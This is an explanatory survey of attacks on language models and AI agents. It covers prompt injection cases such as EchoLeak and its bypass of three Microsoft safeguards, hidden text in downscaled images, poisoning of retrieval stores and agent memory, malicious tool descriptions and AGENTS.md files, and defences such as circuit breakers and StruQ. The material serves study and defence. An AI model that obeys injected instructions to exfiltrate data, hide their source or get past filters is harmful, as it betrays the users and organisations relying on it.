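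Such a classifier can also be built to detect the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model in which a Latin phrase, planted during pretraining, switches the output from English to French. Classifiers that identify the language from the model's internal numbers still labeled it English through most of the later layers, so a defender watching for early signs of French would have missed the switch.

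Removing a backdoor is harder still. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention units most involved in handling such a trigger with the ten most important for the output language. Depending on the model's size, three to six units were on both lists, so removing the trigger's units would also damage ordinary use of language. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) found internal features that responded reliably to a trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the behaviour. Features in the stream of numbers passed from layer to layer gave better control.

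Hu and colleagues doubt that developers can guarantee clean training data, since a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document and the ones in their study read like ordinary prose. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, because whatever the trigger is, the attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the command.

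## 2022–2026: Hidden instructions in documents and web pages

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an e-mail, document or web page that an application then passes to the model. Unlike planting a backdoor in an agent, this does not require getting text into the training data, and the attack does not have to survive later training. The instructions can be in ordinary English, so the attacker does not need the gradients or long searches used to produce most adversarial text.

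### Why a model follows a stranger's text

The mail company's summariser receives the system prompt, the employee's request and the stranger's message as a single sequence of tokens. The model then calculates

P(next token | system prompt, request, message)

adds a token, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. All the text to the right of the bar affects the result through the same calculation. In training, the model has processed a great many instructions followed by text that carries them out. An instruction therefore makes such a reply more likely, even when it appears in the stranger's message.

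Programs usually mark where each part of the model's input begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority. But the markers are tokens too, so they only make the model less likely to follow instructions hidden in a document or web page, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a database flaw that has a complete fix. The developer sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database works out what the command does before it handles the visitor's text, so nothing in that text can become a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar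 fix. He writes that a model doesn't separate instructions from other text, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'".

### From a Twitter joke to hidden web text

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that instructions in a text could override a request to translate it. He asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to write a taunt instead. GPT-3 wrote the taunt, even when the prompt included a warning that the passage might contain such tricks. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Others had noticed the problem that May, and one security company had reported it to OpenAI as "command injection".

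Willison also collected early attempts at a defence. Goodside suggested putting the passage in quotation marks, in a strict data format. Another user got around this by writing what looked like the end of the quotation, followed by a new instruction. Others proposed asking a second model whether an attack had taken place, but an example showed that the hostile text could include an instruction for the second model to answer no. One of OpenAI's models already accepted instructions and input separately, but instructions in the input still worked on it.

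Within days, people tried the method on a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. They got it to reveal its prompt and to threaten the president. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection.

In these cases, the attacker was the person typing. Goodside's method, for example, let users embarrass a company. *Not what you've signed up for*, published in February 2023 by Kai Greshake and colleagues, described how a third party could attack the users themselves. The researchers put instructions in a web page as text that visitors could not see. When a chatbot read the page on a user's behalf, it followed the hidden text instead of its own rules. In one demonstration, Microsoft's Bing Chat tried to get personal details out of the user.

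### From a hostile message to a leaked price list

Suppose the mail company's agent can search the archive and open files, and an attacker wants its confidential price list.

1. The attacker poses as a supplier and sends a message about delivery terms. One paragraph asks whoever prepares a comparison of suppliers to look up the company's current prices and add them to the web address of a picture on the attacker's site.
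2. The spam filter scores the message. It contains ordinary business vocabulary and no sales pitch, so it passes and goes into the archive.
3. A week later, an employee asks the agent to compare suppliers' delivery terms. The program retrieves the ten messages that best match the request. The attacker's message is among them because the attacker wrote it to match.
4. The program joins the system prompt, the request and the ten messages into one prompt. The model's output asks for the price list, and the program opens it because the employee is allowed to read it.
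5. The model writes the comparison and adds a picture whose address ends with the prices.
6. The employee's mail program tries to load the picture, which sends the full address to the attacker's server. The server records it and returns nothing. The employee sees a correct comparison and a broken image.

No single component has an obvious bug. The filter was looking for spam, the employee had permission to open the file, and mail programs routinely load pictures. The attack needs access to private data, exposure to a stranger's text, and a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

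### EchoLeak

Researchers at the security firm Aim Security carried out an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files. They reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public in June as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's disclosure.

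Copilot could not send e-mail on its own, so the researchers made it put the stolen data in a web address. The attack got past three Microsoft safeguards.

| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming text | The message read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient. |
| A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers | The answer used a second, less common way of writing links, with the address at the end of the text. The filter did not recognize it. |
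| A list of approved sites from which the answer could load pictures | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address passed to it, including the attacker's. |

The attack needed a picture because a link would have leaked data only if the employee clicked it. The message also contained an instruction not to mention the message, so Copilot's answer did not reveal the instruction's source. Researchers describe the attack as "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open the message or follow a link, although the victim does have to ask Copilot a question that causes it to retrieve the message.

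Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft knew of no customers attacked this way. The same work describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request carrying the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace of it on its own network. OpenAI fixed the problem in August 2025, and no victims are known.

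Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract real data from a product in use. This is true only if attacks that require a click are excluded. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in the same product, Microsoft's Copilot, in February 2024. A phishing e-mail made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, encoded in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

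*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' report, presented the attack as a new technique, "LLM Scope Violation", in which a model uses an outsider's text to reach data that the outsider could not. Willison described it as an extended variant of leaks already found in a dozen products. The 2024 case supports Willison on the basic method. Aim's contribution was to combine that method with three bypasses so that no click was necessary.

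### July 2026 and the evidence of criminal use

Four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. The targets included a browser assistant and an agent's stored memory. Constantin (2026) argues in *AI agent security* that all four attacks exploited the same underlying flaw.

One of them, by Manifold Security, involved Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic browser extension that can read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The extension has nine built-in tasks that run when the user clicks. It did not check whether a person had made the click, so any other extension in the same browser could forge one with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's mail. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, and critical for users who had set Claude to act without asking.

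The forged click started a task that Anthropic had written, and the model carried it out as intended, so the attack did not depend on the model confusing data with instructions. The fault was in ordinary code, and a developer can fix it in an afternoon because browsers record whether a click came from the user or from a script. Constantin is right that the extension, like a model reading hostile mail, acted without establishing who was asking, but nobody has a complete fix for the model's flaw.

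The evidence that criminals use prompt injection is weaker than the research would suggest. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way. Developing a tool shows intent and some investment, but it is much weaker evidence than a documented theft. People with smaller aims already use the technique. Job applicants have put hidden instructions in their CVs to get better ratings from screening software, and in 2025 researchers found academic papers containing hidden requests for AI reviewers to write favourable reports.

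### A sheep that shrinks into a wolf

Most of the attacks so far hid text in messages and web pages. In 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits hid text in images, using a method that other researchers had developed to attack image classifiers.

Many classifiers accept pictures of only one size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so a program shrinks each picture first. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) noticed in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* that common shrinking methods ignore most of the picture. The simplest method reduces a 4 by 4 picture to 2 by 2 by keeping 4 of its 16 pixels. An attacker can put one picture in those 4 pixels and use the other 12 to make people see a different one.

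More elaborate methods average neighbouring pixels, but often only a few. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a row of nine pixels that a program shrinks to two. The first new pixel is the average of the third and fourth original pixels, and the second is a copy of the seventh. The other six original pixels have no effect on the result.

Suppose every pixel in the row has a brightness of 200, and the attacker wants the small version to have values of 100 and 60. The attacker only needs to set the third and fourth pixels to 100 and the seventh to 60. If the program ignores the same share of pixels vertically, only about one pixel in nine affects the small picture. A program that averaged every pixel in each half of the row would produce about 156 and 169, which would mostly erase the hidden picture.

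For a whole photograph, the attacker looks for the smallest change *Δ* to the visible picture *S* that makes its small version match a target *T*:

minimize ‖*Δ*‖² subject to ‖scale(*S* + *Δ*) − *T*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

The second expression limits the difference between each pixel of the small picture and the target to at most *ε*. This resembles the search that Szegedy and colleagues used for adversarial examples, but it involves no neural network. Shrinking takes a fixed weighted average of the original pixels, so the attacker needs to know the shrinking method and the final size, but nothing about the model.

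Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated this calculation and tested it on four commercial image-recognition services, which did not disclose how they shrank pictures. To find out, they sent test pictures that would reveal a recognizable animal only if the service used a particular method and size. They calculated that 150 test pictures would cover 100 sizes and six methods. They then prepared 935 photographs that did not resemble sheep but would each shrink into a picture of one. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as their top answer for every photograph. Microsoft's Azure labelled more than 60% of them as sheep with over 90% confidence. In a separate example, all four services labelled a picture as a wolf when it looked like a sheep to people.

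*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that antialiasing, which averages over all the pixels when shrinking a picture, stopped the attack and slowed processing by only a couple of percent. Quiring and colleagues devised a defence that cleans the few pixels that most influence the smaller picture before shrinking begins, and claimed that it stopped every variant. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) then found ways around such defences by combining the shrinking trick with an ordinary search for adversarial examples. Because this combined attack is stronger, the result does not mean that the original attack works against a defended program.

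Five years later, many AI products still shrank pictures in the old way. In Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the hidden picture contained written instructions. The team identified each product's shrinking method by submitting checkerboards, concentric circles and similar patterns, which each method distorts differently. They then chose pictures with large dark areas and adjusted the pixels that most affected the shrunken version, so that shrinking turned the dark areas red and revealed black lettering that was invisible at full size.

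The main demonstration used Google's Gemini CLI, an assistant that runs in a command window. The researchers connected it to the automation service Zapier using the default settings, which let the assistant use Zapier's tools without asking for permission. When a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, the assistant e-mailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. The attack also worked on Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and several other products. Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, showed the user the full-size picture but gave the model a smaller version.

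Switching to a supposedly safer scaling method has not reliably prevented the attack. Xiao and colleagues suggested in 2017 that bicubic scaling, which weighs 16 pixels for each new one, would resist it better. By 2019, Baidu's service was using bicubic scaling and the attack worked on it. The Trail of Bits technique is most effective on bicubic scaling. Trail of Bits therefore advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least to show users the picture that the model will receive. Xiao and colleagues had also recommended limiting input sizes in 2017. Other processing steps, including changes to audio, can hide instructions too, according to Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a summary of a later talk.

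### Evasion or a confused deputy?

From the beginning, some researchers treated prompt injection as a known problem. An academic paper that Willison linked to in 2022 classed such attacks as handcrafted adversarial examples, which would make prompt injection a kind of evasion. His post also linked to the universal triggers that Wallace and colleagues had found in 2019.

David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a 1980s term for a program that misuses its authority at the request of someone who lacks it. Suppose a print service can read every file on a company's network. An employee who is not allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it, and the service does so because its own permissions allow it. Developers can fix this by making the service check whether the employee is allowed to read the file.

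The evasion account works well for applications that only return an answer. Goodside's translator had no authority to misuse, so it just gave the wrong output. Hidden text raises a CV's score much as good words got spam past a filter. Evasion also describes one part of EchoLeak, in which the researchers reworded their message until it passed Microsoft's first safeguard, a classifier. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can always find another wording.

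The evasion account omits who wrote the text, which matters most for agents. A photograph of a stop sign shows a stop sign whoever took it, so an image classifier's right answer depends only on the picture. But whether an agent should send out a price list depends on who asked, because the same sentence is a legitimate request from an employee and an attack from a stranger. A model could interpret every message correctly and still leak the file if it did not keep track of who wrote what. Under the deputy account, this is the problem, and the harm should depend on the model's authority. That fits the mail system, where the hostile message could distort the summariser's output, whereas it could make the agent open and leak a file.

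The same image-scaling technique worked on classifiers and assistants six years apart, but this is weak evidence for the view that nothing is new. In both cases the model interpreted the shrunken image correctly. The classifiers recognised a sheep or a wolf, and the assistants read the text. Quiring and colleagues point out that the attack would work even on a network that resisted all adversarial examples. Antialiasing can stop the shrinking trick in both kinds of system. In the assistants, though, the trick only hid the instructions, and a model may follow the same instructions when they are in plain view.

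The forged click in Claude for Chrome is the purest example of a confused deputy and the easiest to fix. David C argues that language models are different because they are "inherently confusable". The print service can check permissions because each request arrives with the name of the person who made it. A model's output depends on the whole prompt, so no check on the output can establish whether the employee's words or the stranger's caused it. David C expects that training models to resist such instructions will reduce the risk without removing it, and considers it more important to restrict what a model may do after it reads a stranger's text.

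David C bases his warning on the history of SQL injection. Researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and they became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to safer defaults. Companies are now building generative AI into most of their software, and he fears a similar wave of breaches. He thinks developers who use language models will probably never have a complete fix like the one that eventually became available to web developers.

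## 2023–2026: Agents' memory, tools and software packages

A hidden instruction in a web page can influence an agent only while the page is in its prompt. But agents also search document stores, keep notes between sessions, and install tools and software packages. An attacker who plants something in these documents, notes, tools or packages may have to reach the agent only once, because the agent will load it again in later tasks.

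### Planting answers in a document store

A retrieval-augmented program uses a small neural network to convert the question and every stored text into embeddings, which are similar when the texts are about similar things. It then adds to the prompt the texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who picks a question and a false answer in advance. The program must fetch the attacker's planted text for that question, and the LLM must give the false answer after reading it. These requirements can conflict, since a copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer. The attacker therefore joins two parts, one that resembles the question and one that states the false answer as fact.

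Suppose an attacker wants the mail company's summariser to give the wrong bank account for a supplier. The program fetches the ten messages most similar to an employee's question, and genuine messages have similarity scores between 0.6 and 0.8. Five messages that open with the question an employee would ask might score 0.9 and take half of the ten places, however large the archive is.

In the experiments, planting five texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 genuine texts produced the false answer for 97% of the chosen questions on one dataset. The attacker could not read the store, query the LLM or examine the retrieval program. The attacker did have to guess the question and get the texts into the store, and getting them in is easier with a public wiki than with a company's contracts.

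The planted texts contain no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands will miss them. Rephrasing the question and screening for unnatural text did not stop the attack either. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to a single text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a filter that discards planted texts before the LLM reads them. It detects them because they overlap with the question much more than genuine texts, which usually cover a broader subject. An attacker who knew of this filter could reduce the overlap, but the texts would then rank lower in retrieval.

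### False examples in an agent's memory

Many agents store their past tasks and fetch the most similar ones as examples for a new task. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted false examples in such memories, each with a harmful action and a trigger phrase. They wanted the agent to fetch these examples whenever a request contained the trigger, and never otherwise. They searched for a trigger that minimizes

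−(average distance from ordinary requests) + *λ* · (average distance from the centre of the triggered requests)

where the distances are between embeddings and *λ* sets the balance. The first term moves requests with the trigger away from everything else in the memory, and the second gathers them in one place, where the only records nearby are the attacker's. The search replaces tokens one at a time, using the gradient method from HotFlip, and keeps only triggers that read naturally and make the harmful action likely.

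The paper's summary gives an average success rate above 80%, but that matches only the retrieval step. Across agents for driving, answering questions and handling hospital records, the agents retrieved only planted records for 81.2% of requests with the trigger, and 62.6% of requests led to the harmful result. Even 62.6% may be too high. When the question-answering agent ran on Llama 3, it retrieved only planted records for 58.4% of requests, and 22.5% of those led to the planted action, or about 13% of all requests. The end-to-end success rate was nevertheless reported as 72.3%, which probably includes many errors that the attack did not cause, because this agent got more than half of its questions wrong without any attack.

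Chen and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could write to the memory and get the trigger into the victim's request. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, dropped both assumptions. Their attack, MINJA, uses only ordinary requests:

1. The attacker, a normal user of a hospital's agent, asks for patient A's prescription and adds a false note that A's data is now stored under patient B.
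2. The agent writes that it should look up B, and does so. It saves the request and its steps in a memory that all users share.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter note. The agent fetches the first record as an example and follows the same steps. After several rounds the note is gone, and the memory holds normal-looking requests about A, followed by steps that fetch B's data.
4. A member of staff asks for A's prescription. The agent fetches these records and returns B's.

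On agents that used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the attacker planted records in 98.2% of attempts, and the attack produced the attacker's chosen steps in 76.8% of cases. The attack depends on shared memory, which Dong and colleagues say is common. Without it, they say, an attacker could take over someone's account, but that is much harder.

### One message, many sessions

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) joined existing test tasks into 155 sequences of separate sessions and added the attacker's text to a single tool result in the first session. The text might, for example, claim that the user wants all outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. The mail company's agent might leak one invoice without memory, but with memory it could save the preference and apply it to every later invoice. In the tests, the text could affect later sessions only through memory.

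The table shows the share of later tasks in which an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did what the attacker wanted. Another model produced the optimized text by repeatedly rewriting the attacker's message, using the results of practice runs.

| Memory system | What it stores | Plain text | Optimized text | Memory already holding about 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
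| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | Layers, with a core that is always loaded | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | Facts linked to past episodes | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

With the plain text, every system except Mem0 stored some form of the message in more than 97% of runs, so the differences between systems mostly arose after storage. Graphiti kept the whole message, but its search returned only the relations it had extracted, which often omitted the instruction. With four of the systems, the agent acted on the message in only about a quarter of the sessions where it was retrieved.

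The message could also multiply, because when an agent followed the instruction, the record of that session went into memory too. Later sessions could then find that record and treat it as a precedent. Deleting the original message would leave these copies in place.

The last column is probably the best guide to an assistant that someone has used for months, because the attacker's text has to compete with many ordinary memories. Its tasks also came from four different fields of work, which by itself lowered the rates. But an attack that rarely succeeds on any one task can still do damage over time. With Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of these sequences.

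### Buttons that plant recommendations

Companies are already trying to influence what assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in e-mail traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a recommendation. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the reader's assistant with a request already filled in. In these cases, the request also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies worked in finance, health, law and other fields, and one sold security products.

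Every case involved a real business rather than criminals. Microsoft traced the method to free software that its makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory". The count covers attempts, and Microsoft did not say how many succeeded. Results varied between assistants and over time, and several behaviours previously reported in Microsoft's Copilot no longer worked.

The link puts the company's words where the user would normally type. A safeguard that screens web pages and documents for malicious instructions may let the request through because it looks like the user's own. Users can find and delete the entry in their assistant's saved memories, but they first have to suspect that something is wrong.

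### How this differs from poisoned training data

A planted memory works as soon as the program fetches it, without any model being trained on it, and later training can't weaken it. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, had to plant 250 documents before training began to make a language model produce gibberish. An attacker's text in a document store only has to rank among the best matches for one question, so its share of the store and the size of the model don't matter much.

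Poisoned memory also survives a change of model. If the mail company replaced its LLM, a backdoor in the old model's parameters would disappear, but a false bank account in the agent's notes would remain. However, the company can read and correct its notes, which it cannot do with a model's parameters. Poisoned memory also does narrower damage, since it affects the organization that uses it rather than everyone who builds on a poisoned model.

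### Tool descriptions and instruction files

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024, lets a developer connect an agent to tools that run on other companies' servers. Each server supplies a name, a description and a list of inputs for every tool, and the agent's program puts these in the model's prompt so that the model can choose which tool to use.

Whoever runs a server therefore writes part of the prompt. Suppose the mail company connects a currency converter. The server's owner could write in the tool's description that the agent must include the supplier notes in a "reference" field with every conversion. The notes would then go to the owner, and an employee who sees only the tool's name would not notice. The owner can also exaggerate the tool's merits in the description so that the model picks it more often than its rivals.

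*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, describes tools that behave well when a company inspects them and change afterwards. The converter's owner could add the sentence about supplier notes a month after approval, without changing anything on the company's machines.

Coding agents have a similar weakness. Many read a file called AGENTS.md in their working folder, normally used to explain a project's conventions. In October 2026, TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reported that the security firm Forever Security had found a malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for the agent to install a malicious package and send out session tokens, which would let a thief use the customer's accounts without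 a password.

The firm says it stopped the attack before it did any real damage, and that it reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It could not establish how the file arrived, but suspects that a compromised website made the browser download it, which can happen without a click. Although this is good evidence that somebody tried the method, it is one firm's account of one machine and therefore weak evidence of how common the method is.

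Forever Security argues that the companies have no bug to patch, because the agents are meant to follow instruction files. That is true of the model, but a developer could still make the program ignore any instruction file the user has not approved.

### Model files that run code

All three versions of the mail system depend on a model file, and loading one can be dangerous whatever the model does. Python programmers often save models with pickle, a standard tool for storing objects. A pickle file lists steps for rebuilding an object, and those steps can call any function on the machine that the file's author names, including one that runs system commands. An attacker could therefore write a spam filter file that copies the company's mail as soon as the server loads it.

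*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) argues that ordinary attacks like this one are often more practical than the mathematical attacks that most research covers. It reports that in early 2024 investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They were still finding models there that abused pickle in early 2025, although developers had added several protections.

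Hugging Face's own remedy is a file format called safetensors. A safetensors file has a short header that lists the name, size and position of each table of numbers, followed by the numbers. A program loads it by copying the numbers into memory, without running any code from the file. The format protects only the parameter file. Some uploads also include Python code for running the model, and a user who allows that code to run faces the same danger as before. Safetensors also does not protect against backdoors, because they are in the numbers.

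Old file formats are hard to retire. Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets developers add small custom functions to a model, and it once ran any code in a saved model file. Newer versions have a safe mode that blocks this. But Smith and Ingram explain that Keras still loads files from older versions without this protection, so an attacker can disguise a new malicious file as an old one. They attribute the slow progress to most developers caring more about a model's performance than its security.

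### Packages and skills

AI systems also depend on many ordinary software packages. In late 2022, an attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index of Python software. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, had a genuine package of the same name in its own index for test versions. Python's installer gave priority to the public index, so people who installed a test version of PyTorch got the attacker's package without choosing it or seeing its name. The package sent out usernames, settings and files from their home folders.

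Package attacks continued in 2026. Yang and colleagues cite a May report by the security firm Socket about a campaign to steal cryptocurrency that reached 34 packages in three public indexes. The planted AGENTS.md file also relied on a public index, and the package it named had gone unnoticed for about two years. A programmer might have wondered why a project needed that package, but an agent that installs packages on instruction removes that check.

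Agents have also brought a new kind of package called a skill, a folder of written instructions for a task, often with scripts, which an agent loads when the task comes up. The instructions can mislead the model, and the scripts can run harmful code. A virus scanner may miss a harmful instruction written in English, and Truong-Le and colleagues add that attackers can spread the harmful behaviour over several files or keep part of it on a remote server. As with shared models, a digital signature does not show that a skill is safe.

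### 284 published attacks

Truong-Le and colleagues published their review in November 2026. They searched for papers, security advisories and incident reports up to July, screened 186 sources and kept 98. From these they identified 284 separate attacks and put each in one class. They counted two attacks separately if they differed in mechanism or in how they entered the system, but not if they differed only in wording, goal or the model under attack.

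| Class | Sources | Attacks | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and actions | 21 | 70 | 24.7% |
| Prompt injection | 38 | 57 | 20.1% |
| Skills and supply chain | 17 | 51 | 18.0% |
| Memory and retrieval | 21 | 34 | 12.0% |
| Computer use and coding agents | 10 | 24 | 8.5% |
| Backdoors | 14 | 19 | 6.7% |
| Attacks between agents | 12 | 18 | 6.3% |
| Goals and planning | 4 | 11 | 3.9% |

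Two people coded the sources independently. Together they recorded 367 attacks, but only 164 appeared on both lists, and they agreed on the class for 79% of those. A third step settled the differences, so the final total depends a good deal on judgement about what counts as one attack.

The review also lists 452 safeguards, but only two concern recovery after an attack. This gap is serious for memory, where 31 of the 34 attacks take effect only when an agent later fetches the planted material. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) likewise found little work on defending memory, and most of that work addresses attacks like AgentPoison and MINJA.

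Truong-Le and colleagues warn that the shares do not show which attacks are common in practice. Researchers publish new attacks, so repeated use of an old one does not raise the count, but a paper with five variations may add five. The tool class has 3.3 attacks per source and prompt injection has 1.5, a difference large enough to put tools first. The collection also mixes attacks on real users with laboratory tests and attacks described on paper.

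Another review, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), counted papers instead of attacks. Of its 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, 66% dealt with hostile input such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, and only 4.7% dealt with weaknesses in what agents do, such as misuse of tools. The two reviews also cover different years and define their categories differently, so neither share measures the risk that a company faces.

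Calculating an incident rate would require knowing how many agents are in use, how many of them attackers targeted and how many they harmed. Companies have little reason to publish the last figure, and some will not know it, because the only visible effect of a poisoned memory may be a biased recommendation.

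## 2023–2026: Defences inside the model, tested again

Agents have to read untrusted text to be useful, so developers have tried to make language models resist the attacks it may contain. They mostly adapted defences that researchers had built for image classifiers. Adversarial training became training on attack prompts, randomised smoothing became a vote over the model's responses to misspelled copies of a prompt, and detectors of altered images became filters that score a prompt before the model reads it. Researchers reported attack success rates near zero for many of the new defences, as they had for the image defences. Most of the new defences then failed against attacks tailored to them.

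### Training the model to refuse

Developers teach a chatbot to refuse by having people compare answers to harmful requests and training the model towards the answers they prefer. This training covers only the kinds of request that somebody thought of in advance. Adversarial training in the strict sense would search at every step for the most effective prompt against the current model. For images, this search takes only a few gradient calculations. For text, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* estimates that greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the 2023 search for jailbreak suffixes, needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image.

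Zou, Phan and colleagues argued in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) that refusal training leaves a model able to write the harmful answer once an attacker gets past the refusal. Their method, circuit breakers, tries to remove that ability. Each layer of the network turns the text into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. The training program compares the representations of the model being trained with those of a frozen copy of the original model, using two sets of text.

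On harmful answers, the penalty is

max(0, cos(*r*, *r*₀))

where *r* is the new model's representation, *r*₀ is the frozen copy's, and cos measures how closely their directions agree. Suppose *r*₀ is (3, 4). If *r* is also (3, 4), the penalty is 1. If training moves *r* to (4, −3), which is at right angles to *r*₀, the penalty is 0. On ordinary conversations, the penalty is instead the distance between the two representations, which keeps the model's normal behaviour intact. Training begins with all the weight on the harmful answers and ends with equal weight on both sets. When a trained model starts on a harmful answer, its representations no longer lead to the rest of that answer, and the output tends to break down.

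The table shows how often versions of Mistral 7B, an open model, complied with harmful requests.

| Test | Refusal training | Adversarial training against GCG | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Prompts that another model rewrites repeatedly | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average of ten tests, one without an attack | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
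| Conversation score (out of 10, higher is better) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

Adversarial training protected best against the attack used in training and much less well against others, as it had with images. It also made the model worse at conversation, while circuit breakers barely did.

A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against these models. The attack adjusts the embeddings of the input directly, so it requires the model's parameters and can't be carried out by typing into a chat window. Zou and colleagues had tried a weaker version of this attack and called it unrealistically strong. Schwinn's result shows that the models could still produce harmful answers, but not that an ordinary user could obtain them.

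Other defences check the representations for signs of a jailbreak without changing them. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes attacks that defeat such checks by searching for a prompt that produces both a harmful answer and representations that look harmless. The search succeeded even though the checks covered thousands of numbers at once.

### Separating instructions from data

Early telephone networks carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to play the right tone, so people used it to make free calls until the companies moved the signals to a separate channel. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar separation for language models.

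StruQ uses a program to put the developer's instruction and the outside text in separate sections, divided by reserved tokens, and to delete anything in the outside text that imitates those tokens. It also fine-tunes the model on ordinary examples and on examples whose outside text contains an extra instruction that the correct answer ignores. Unlike a database, the model still receives both sections as a single sequence of tokens and has to learn to treat them differently.

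On a Llama model defended with StruQ, hand-written injections succeeded less than 2% of the time. An attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt succeeded 9% of the time, down from 97%, but GCG still succeeded 58% of the time, also down from 97%. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that StruQ was not fully secure. OpenAI later deployed a related scheme in GPT-4o mini that gave the developer, the user and tool output different levels of priority.

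### Voting over misspelled copies

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted this method to language models after noticing that GCG suffixes are fragile. With some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a suffix's characters cut the attack's success rate below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of a prompt, changes a few characters at random in each, and runs the model on all of them. If more than half of the replies comply with a harmful request, it returns one of those. Otherwise, it returns one of the others. If each altered copy has a probability *α* of failing to jailbreak the model, the chance that the defence works is

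Σ C(*N*, *t*) · *α*ᵗ · (1 − *α*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for *t* from *N*/2 to *N*

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With *α* at 80%, one copy would stop 80% of attacks and ten copies would stop 99.4%, but ten copies also require ten runs of the model.

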